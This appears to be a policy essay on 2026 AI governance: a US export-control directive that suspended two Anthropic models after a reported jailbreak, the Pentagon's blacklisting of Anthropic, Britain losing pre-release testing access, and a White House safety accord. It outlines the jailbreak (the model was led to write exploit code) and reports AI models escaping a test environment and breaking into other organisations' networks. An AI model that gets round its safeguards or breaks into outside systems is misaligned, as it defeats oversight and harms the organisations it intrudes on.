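In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, and the company complied by switching off its two newest models for all users worldwide. Because the letter was private, members of Congress had less information than members of the European Parliament, who could read the code of practice they objected to because the European Commission had published it. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, which had declared it a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials relied on older statutes in both cases, so Congress did not vote on either decision.

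### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

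Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also let the government help choose those partners. The White House had reportedly planned a 90-day period but shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

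Trump did not require anyone to report to Congress on how the reviews went. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to members that he had not defined a covered frontier model, and that the government could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus, had already objected to what companies could still release under the order, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

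Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized compulsory licensing. This disclaimer covered only that section, and another clause preserved the powers that agencies already had by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use an older statute to impose a license requirement without violating the order. Companies could still easily have taken the disclaimer as a promise that the government would not block their releases.

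### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

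Lutnick did not explain the danger in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had told the company orally about a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

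David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports him as saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company had refused. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request, gave a milder account in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She said the researchers had tested Fable on code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they asked it to fix the code.

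Anthropic then ran its own comparison and found that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This evidence is more specific than anything Sacks offered, but it comes from the company and an expert it chose. The government could have answered it by publishing test results or by showing them to a congressional committee in private.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

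The Commerce Department does not normally publish such letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used them to stop particular chip exports to China. The department sometimes follows them with public rules. Outsiders could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

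Anthropic's engineers met officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The company says the classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted American organizations from the restrictions on Mythos, but left those on Fable in place. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

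The government attached conditions to lifting the controls. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes earlier government access to its most capable future models. The company presented these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work. They are still unusual as voluntary commitments, because Anthropic negotiated them while the government was keeping its best product off the market.

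The possibility of export controls had influenced Anthropic before the directive. In the preceding weeks, officials had considered them because the company had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the access and the officials dropped the idea, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. A legislature can do very little when a company gives way before anybody issues an order.

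### Is access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department inform a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

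That regulation is a poor fit for what Lutnick did. A letter from Senator Wyden's office describes military-intelligence users as a narrow subset of foreign military, intelligence and security bodies, so narrow that members of both parties worked in 2022 to extend the department's power to others. Lutnick relied on the regulation to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or intended use. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

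It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable only sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's source code or weights (its parameters). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release, and cites the department's 2016 explanation that potential access to a technology does not reveal it.

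The government could reply that a rival can obtain some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on a very large number of Fable's answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

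Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so an answer that helps somebody build a cyber weapon might be controlled too. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

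In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics also cited this as evidence that the department did not already have that power.

### What a court could review

A court might never have reached these arguments. In *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must instead show that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers.

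This is very hard to do. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist, and Katsas (2022) set out the test for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough, and judges give the government further leeway on national security. Katsas quoted an earlier ruling that compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

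The textile company lost. It too had relied on a pending bill, which would have explicitly given the department the disputed power, and Katsas answered that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear prohibition. The argument based on the Remote Access Security Act would probably have failed for the same reason.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. As with Biden's reporting rule for AI developers, the government withdrew the measure before a court decided whether it was lawful.

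That left Congress as the main forum, though the 2018 act helps it only a little. The president must tell two committees in advance about proposed amendments to the export regulations and explain the reasons. Lutnick applied the existing regulations to one company without amending them, so the president apparently had no duty to notify the committees.

### The letters from Congress

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, six days after the directive. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They had to ask Lutnick to confirm which regulation he had used, because they knew of his letter only from public accounts and conversations with experts.

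The members asked several good questions, including whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested those models by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix it before the order. A documented answer would have shown whether Sacks's account was right. The members offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting.

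Lutnick relaxed the controls on the day of their deadline and lifted them four days later. The letter may have added to the pressure on him, but so did an open letter from 42 security executives and researchers, and Anthropic was already negotiating with his department.

On 3 August, when both models were available again, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susan Wiles. Their letter was mostly about how the administration would handle the next case, and it made nine requests (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

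The senators asked how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They asked whether the administration would again use export controls on foreign nationals inside the United States, and how this was consistent with existing law. They also asked which agencies and officials make the decisions, and whether independent experts can take part in testing. Other questions covered what notice a company gets, how it can submit technical evidence, and how it can appeal.

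In another request, the senators asked what law officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls, and how they document such demands under federal records and freedom of information laws. This is probably the most useful of the nine requests, because it covers informal pressure that never becomes an order. The last two requests concern disruption to users and allies, and the risk that American restrictions drive customers toward Chinese models.

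The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. They could not compel one, because all five belonged to the minority party and did not write on behalf of a committee. They argued that an administration using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed. This is a good principle, but the 2018 act requires advance notice only of changes to the regulations.

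Officials can also answer senators in a private briefing, and neither side has to publish what was said. They could therefore have answered the letter even if no reply becomes public, but companies and voters would still lack an answer. Once Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, a chair can put the same nine requests into a subpoena.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to five of the same officials in mid-May, before both the executive order and the directive. In *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), he praised their work on Mythos, which Anthropic had released to a few partners in April, and asked them six questions. He asked what information companies should have to give the government, which incidents they should report immediately, and what would happen if a company decided not to share its model.

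Banks was mainly concerned with what the government should be able to demand from companies, whereas the five Democrats asked what companies and Congress could expect from the government. He asked a good question about an uncooperative company, but Trump's order of 2 June did not answer it, and ten days later Lutnick turned to export law. Still, Banks was offering advice before a decision rather than asking officials to justify one, so his letter is closer to what Bovens calls consultation. He asked only for a briefing of his staff within 60 days. As a member of the president's party, he may well have had a better chance of getting it than the Democrats had of getting written answers, but the public would learn no more from it.

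### The case for speed and secrecy

If someone finds a way to make a public model write cyberattacks, criminals may be able to copy the method within hours. A letter like Lutnick's takes effect on delivery, without the notice and public comment that an ordinary rule requires. A full public explanation could also teach the jailbreak to more people. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

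The five senators accepted much of this. They began their letter with a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network, and they wrote that the government could not be passive. But they objected that even a justified intervention does damage when nobody can predict the next one, because customers and allies will hesitate to depend on American models. As evidence, they mentioned that a Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June directive, which is weak support because share prices move for many reasons. Their general point is more convincing, because users around the world, including testers working for allied governments, had just lost access to two models overnight.

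The need for speed can explain why Lutnick did not consult anyone on 12 June, but not why the government had still given no official explanation by 18 June. He could have briefed the relevant committees in a closed session over the weekend. The government could also have kept the jailbreak secret while disclosing the legal basis for the decision and which official had made it.

The restriction was also poorly suited to the alleged danger. Because Lutnick used export law, which applies to foreigners, the letter's terms barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using Fable to fix the flaw, while an American criminal could have kept using it. Less capable models, which Anthropic said could find the same software flaws, stayed online throughout.

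Sacks's account is the strongest support for the government's case. If officials showed Anthropic a serious flaw and the company refused to act, an emergency order was a reasonable last resort, and the better safeguards that followed are evidence that it worked. If officials only described a minor flaw orally, as Anthropic says, they issued the order before trying ordinary methods.

Other systems combine speed with published rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts Trump's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when the AI Office may demand access to a model. An article on War on the Rocks proposes a US agency that could restrict a model on the basis of independently validated findings. The government would carry the burden of proof, its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and courts could review them. Under such a law, Lutnick might still have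 acted within a day, but he would then have had to justify the order or let it expire. By the autumn, Congress was considering safety bills but had not passed one.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Some observers suspected that the directive had less to do with a jailbreak than with an older dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which no American company had been designated before. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

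Hegseth welcomed the June directive as further proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic, which weakened the claim that the directive was purely about software flaws. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

The Pentagon used two statutes. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, section 3252 of the defense code lets the Pentagon act alone, without notice or a right of reply, and bars judicial review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Section 4713 of the procurement code provides for 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and review by the D.C. Circuit. But Anthropic (2026) told that court in its brief that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

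### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended both it and Trump's ban on federal use on 26 March (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). Anthropic also challenged the section 4713 designation in Washington, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, and sided with the government.

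Lin made her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had given her the administrative record, the documents meant to justify its actions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this record "slim". Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and she permanently blocked the designation. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her as writing that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". MeriTalk reports that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

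In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the military's position. An army cannot easily plan when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This difficulty is real, but the Pentagon could have solved it by buying a different model. It also does not justify preventing a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defense.

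Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar point to the D.C. Circuit in May. He said that Hegseth was legally obliged to look for less intrusive measures and could have just stopped buying from the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the panel, which included Katsas, upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning seems to apply to any developer that can still update a model after selling access to it.

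Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. At that point, the company had won its challenge to the designation under section 3252 and lost its challenge to the one under section 4713, even though section 3252 gives suppliers fewer rights.

The courts could compel the government to disclose more than the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick could. Lin obtained the government's file and could say publicly how little was in it, whereas nobody outside the government has tested the evidence for the June directive in that way. But judges examined only whether the Pentagon had used its powers lawfully, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without limits set by the supplier. Trump addressed that question on 5 June in a directive that, according to Chatham House, tells agencies to end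 contracts with AI companies that restrict the government's use of their technology.

Congress has some established ways to examine the designation. Both statutes require the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of a decision like Hegseth's and explain why milder measures would not have been enough. These are stricter requirements than Lutnick faced in June. Congress could also use its annual defense authorization bill to narrow the two statutes or set its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that such limits no longer depend on what a company is willing to put in a contract.

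## Britain's loss of access to a new model in 2026

The British government depends on American companies for many of the frontier models that AISI tests, so a decision in Washington can stop some of AISI's work. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. MPs were badly placed to ask why, because six weeks earlier a new prime minister had abolished the department that AISI belonged to, and the Commons had not yet changed its committees to match.

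### The end of AISI's department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and one of his first decisions was to break up DSIT, the science and technology department. He used a machinery of government change, which reorganises departments without a vote on a bill. The government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), on 22 July. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department. AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. No Act had placed AISI in DSIT, so Burnham did not need Parliament's consent to move it.

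The government argued that technology is the foundation of all future industry and should not be treated as a separate sector. There is also a reasonable case for having AISI close to the prime minister, since its findings can concern national security. Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and told MPs in September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government.

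In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. She argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation in 2023. She also pointed out that the AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments, the Cabinet Office and the business department, and that neither contained the government's AI incubator. The minister's split role also complicates scrutiny, because different committees examine the two departments.

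The change interrupted work MPs had already started. On 8 July Liz Kendall, the last secretary of state at DSIT, and Emran Mian, by then its most senior official, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. A week later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, sent them further questions on subjects ranging from altered minutes at a research council to the safe closure of 2G phone networks (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026)). Burnham abolished DSIT within days of her letter.

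### How committees follow departments

Since 1979 the Commons has aimed to have one select committee for each government department. Standing Order 152, one of the House's own rules, lists them. The Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* (2023) explains that the list does not change automatically when a prime minister reorganises departments. The House has to amend the order, in practice on a government motion, and has no deadline for doing so. It can convert an existing committee, whose chair and members then stay in place, or create a new one and elect a chair. After the July 2016 reorganisation, the House did not finish making these changes until October.

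The old committees keep their powers in the meantime, but they may not know whom to question. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after the announcement, Parliament was in summer recess and the government had still not published its ministers' portfolios. The business department repeatedly declined to confirm who the new science minister was, although a Labour Party LinkedIn account had already named him, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

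Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state who had inherited DSIT's work. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reports that she asked them to confirm a list, published in the press but not verified by any minister, of where DSIT's teams were going. She also asked when the moves would be complete, when the government would announce portfolios, and whether online safety and digital infrastructure would keep dedicated ministers. She accepted that spreading technology policy across government had some merit, but feared that important issues would be given lower priority. One of her examples was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face.

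She asked for answers by 21 August. The three ministers replied jointly on 8 September, according to the list of correspondence in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). A week later the committee heard from six witnesses about the break-up. They came from think tanks, scientific bodies and the start-up industry, and none was a minister or official.

The Commons has lost its science committee to a government reorganisation before. In June 2007 Gordon Brown divided two departments into three and abolished the Office of Science and Innovation, which the Science and Technology Committee existed to examine. Within a month the House voted to replace the committee with one covering universities and skills as well as science. Several MPs doubted that the new committee would have enough time for science. Harriet Harman, the minister in charge of Commons business,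 answered that it would have 14 members instead of 11 so that it could set up a science sub-committee.

The outgoing committee asked that its successor at least have "science" in its name (Science and Technology Committee, *Thirteenth Report*, 2007). In 2009, after another reorganisation, the House turned the new committee back into a Science and Technology Committee.

### Which committee covers AISI?

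This time the science committee survived, but with a much smaller official remit. On 14 September 2026 the Commons changed its standing orders, and Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee, responsible only for the Government Office for Science, which provides scientific advice to ministers (Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026)). The Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Neither committee gained formal responsibility for AISI, which was now in the Cabinet Office.

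The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee usually examines the Cabinet Office, so AISI formally falls within its remit, but it mostly deals with the civil service and the constitution. Byrne's committee has taken the lead on AISI, and in October it also questioned the AI companies. It has a good claim to question Narayan because he is also a minister in the business department.

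Onwurah can still pursue the subject. The 2007 report pointed out that the old science committee had investigated illegal drug classification and identity card technology, even though they belonged to other departments, because both depended on scientific evidence. The same argument would cover the testing of AI models. Several committees can therefore examine AISI, but it is not central to any committee's work, and a minister who doesn't want to answer one committee can refer it to another.

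### Warnings in June and July

Before the reorganisation, ministers had often cited AISI's access to unreleased models as a success. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. The US directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, showed how easily such access could be lost.

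Peers discussed the loss of access four days later, in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, warned that the United States would restrict access to its models again. He wanted the government to pay for a British model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds, not billions of dollars. The minister preferred to build up parts of the industry that other countries would need, especially chips. Another peer asked whether the government had asked Washington to promise to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw. The minister declined to discuss American export decisions but said that the two governments were in touch.

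On 8 July, at the last evidence session of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry, Byrne told Narayan that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. He asked how Britain could become less dependent on it. Narayan did not dispute the delay. He spoke mainly about chips, saying that Britain should secure enough of them, buy from more than one supplier and eventually design its own. He also said that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model.

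That was a coherent industrial policy, but a supply of chips does not give AISI the right to test an American company's model. Byrne had asked about the economy as a whole, and the two moved on to data centres without discussing what AISI would do if a company or the US government refused it access to a model.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was blunter in a report on science diplomacy published the same month. It cited the American restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. In the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* (2026), Onwurah said Britain needed a realistic plan or risked having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners". She also doubted that leverage, the basis of the government's approach, would be enough. Less than a month into the usual two-month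 period for a reply, the government had abolished the department that dealt with most of the subject.

### Mythos 5.1 and the Byrne letter

Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it was released. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes it as the first Anthropic model that AISI could not examine before release. Anthropic promoted it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the fields in which AISI looks for risks.

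Two committee chairs wrote to the government in the week after the release, and neither mentioned Mythos 5.1. Onwurah's letter to Narayan on 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was mostly about the break-in at Hugging Face. She asked whether companies had to report such incidents, how confident the government was in their testing before deployment, and whether it still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had described the Bletchley Park testing agreement to MPs in 2023, was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

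Byrne wrote to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, on 7 September to complain that AISI had been slow to arrange a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) explained that his committee had asked in July to see AISI because it needed the evidence to finish its inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent Narayan a copy.

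Some of the delay may be because AISI changed departments in the reorganisation while Byrne was waiting, and because the request came from a committee that did not normally deal with AISI. But it takes little time to acknowledge a letter, and AISI still had the same director and a minister who had appeared before Byrne in July. Since officials give evidence on behalf of ministers, Byrne had good reason to involve Narayan.

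The two chairs would almost certainly have asked about Mythos 5.1 if they had known that AISI had not tested it. The news seems to have reached Parliament through the Financial Times, which had published the story by 9 September. That day Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, and invited all parties to join the discussion (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, 2026). He did not explain why AISI had lacked access to the model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told journalists that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

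The government had some warning that this could happen. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* (2026). The summary also quotes a government source who feared that Mythos 5.1 was the start of a trend. Some officials already suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI but had no confirmation.

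### What AISI told the committee

De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month about Britain's lack of access to the model, in a letter quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). He said Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was in daily contact with the industry and had long-standing arrangements for testing the major developers' models.

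This was the first time a named official had confirmed the central fact to a committee. De Zoete's account also appears to be accurate. A Commission spokesperson told Techzine that the European Union's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either. Anthropic had therefore not singled out Britain. De Zoete described the limits of the release, but MPs also needed to know who had set those limits and whether they would apply to the next model.

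He was more reassuring about AISI's general position. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* (2026) quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships allowed it to test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", such as GPT-6 Astra. This could suggest that Mythos 5.1, an update to an existing model, mattered less. AISI could not have known from its own tests whether this was true, and a public body tests models to avoid relying on the developer's description.

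### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before American partners received the models. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026).

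The American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", but that is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June and of GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. US testers may have gone first in those cases. If not, the policy was newer than the official implied, and Bloomberg did describe it as a change. The request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban, though a delay that lasts until after the release defeats much of the purpose of pre-release testing.

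The White House had apparently made a request, not an order, which would fit the voluntary process in Trump's executive order of 2 June. But Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the June controls, so Anthropic could hardly treat the request as an ordinary favour. There is still no proof that the request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic has not said so and the reports do not give the date of the request.

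Politico's report appeared while Burnham was at the United Nations in New York, proposing that AISI play a leading role in international oversight of AI. British officials played down the report. The government said in a statement that AISI "continues to work closely" with the United States and with both companies, but neither confirmed nor denied the request. No Commons committee could summon the American officials who had made the request, and members of Congress, who could have questioned them, had little reason to take up a British complaint.

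### Narayan's statement in October

Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He did so in a speech at Imperial College London rather than in the Commons, where MPs could have questioned him. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* (2026) reports that he said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the companies so that AISI could "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks had included a meeting of leading AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland.

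The word "retain" suggests that AISI had never lost access, although de Zoete had already told Byrne that it did not have Mythos 5.1. Narayan's only named example was weak evidence that the problem was over, because Google was not one of the two companies that the White House had reportedly asked to hold models back. He did not list the other models, so his audience could not tell whether AISI had received anything new from Anthropic. Asked about this, he said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. Onwurah's committee had said much the same in July.

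Ministers had therefore told Parliament about AISI's successes in May and June but very little about its setback in September. The press revealed that Anthropic had withheld a model and that the White House had asked for such models to be held back. AISI confirmed to Byrne that Anthropic had withheld the model. The only sources for the White House request are unnamed officials, although either of the two governments involved could have confirmed it publicly.

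AISI's move to the centre of government brought the prime minister himself into the discussion. On 30 November Burnham answered questions about AI from the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, less than three months after abolishing the one on digital policy and technology. He also asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Officials' advice to ministers normally stays private, so this was a gain for MPs. However, it depended on Burnham's choice, and the letter covered the dangers of AI, not which models AISI could test.

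### Would a law have secured access?

In its November report, Byrne's committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of the weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, answered critics in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said that forcing companies to submit to testing could make Britain lose the frontier models altogether, and that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

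The events of September weaken his argument, because AISI lost access to a model while Britain was following the voluntary approach he was defending. They also show the limits of legislation. A British law could require companies to have a model tested before they sell it in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Parliament also could not have overruled the White House. A company facing contradictory demands from the two governments would probably obey the American one, which can stop it from exporting anything.

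Parliament could more easily require the British government to report. An Act could oblige the minister to tell a named committee within a few days, in confidence if necessary, when a developer releases a frontier model that AISI has been unable to test. This would serve the same purpose as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2024 request for the names of companies that refused access. The duty would require nothing from Anthropic or the US government, so it would avoid the risk that Reynolds described. If it had been in force, Onwurah and Byrne could have asked about Mythos 5.1 in their letters of the first week of September.

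## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise about safety. Five days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind. In an executive order the same day as the signing, Trump told federal agencies to use the term, though federal law still defines "artificial intelligence" and only Congress can change that.

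### Four layers of control

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft also came to the White House that day, Alaska Native News reports, but neither company signed.

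Each signatory promised four layers of control. Engineers monitor a model during training and deployment for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the model does not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

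The promise about hacking follows a summer of security incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network in July, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

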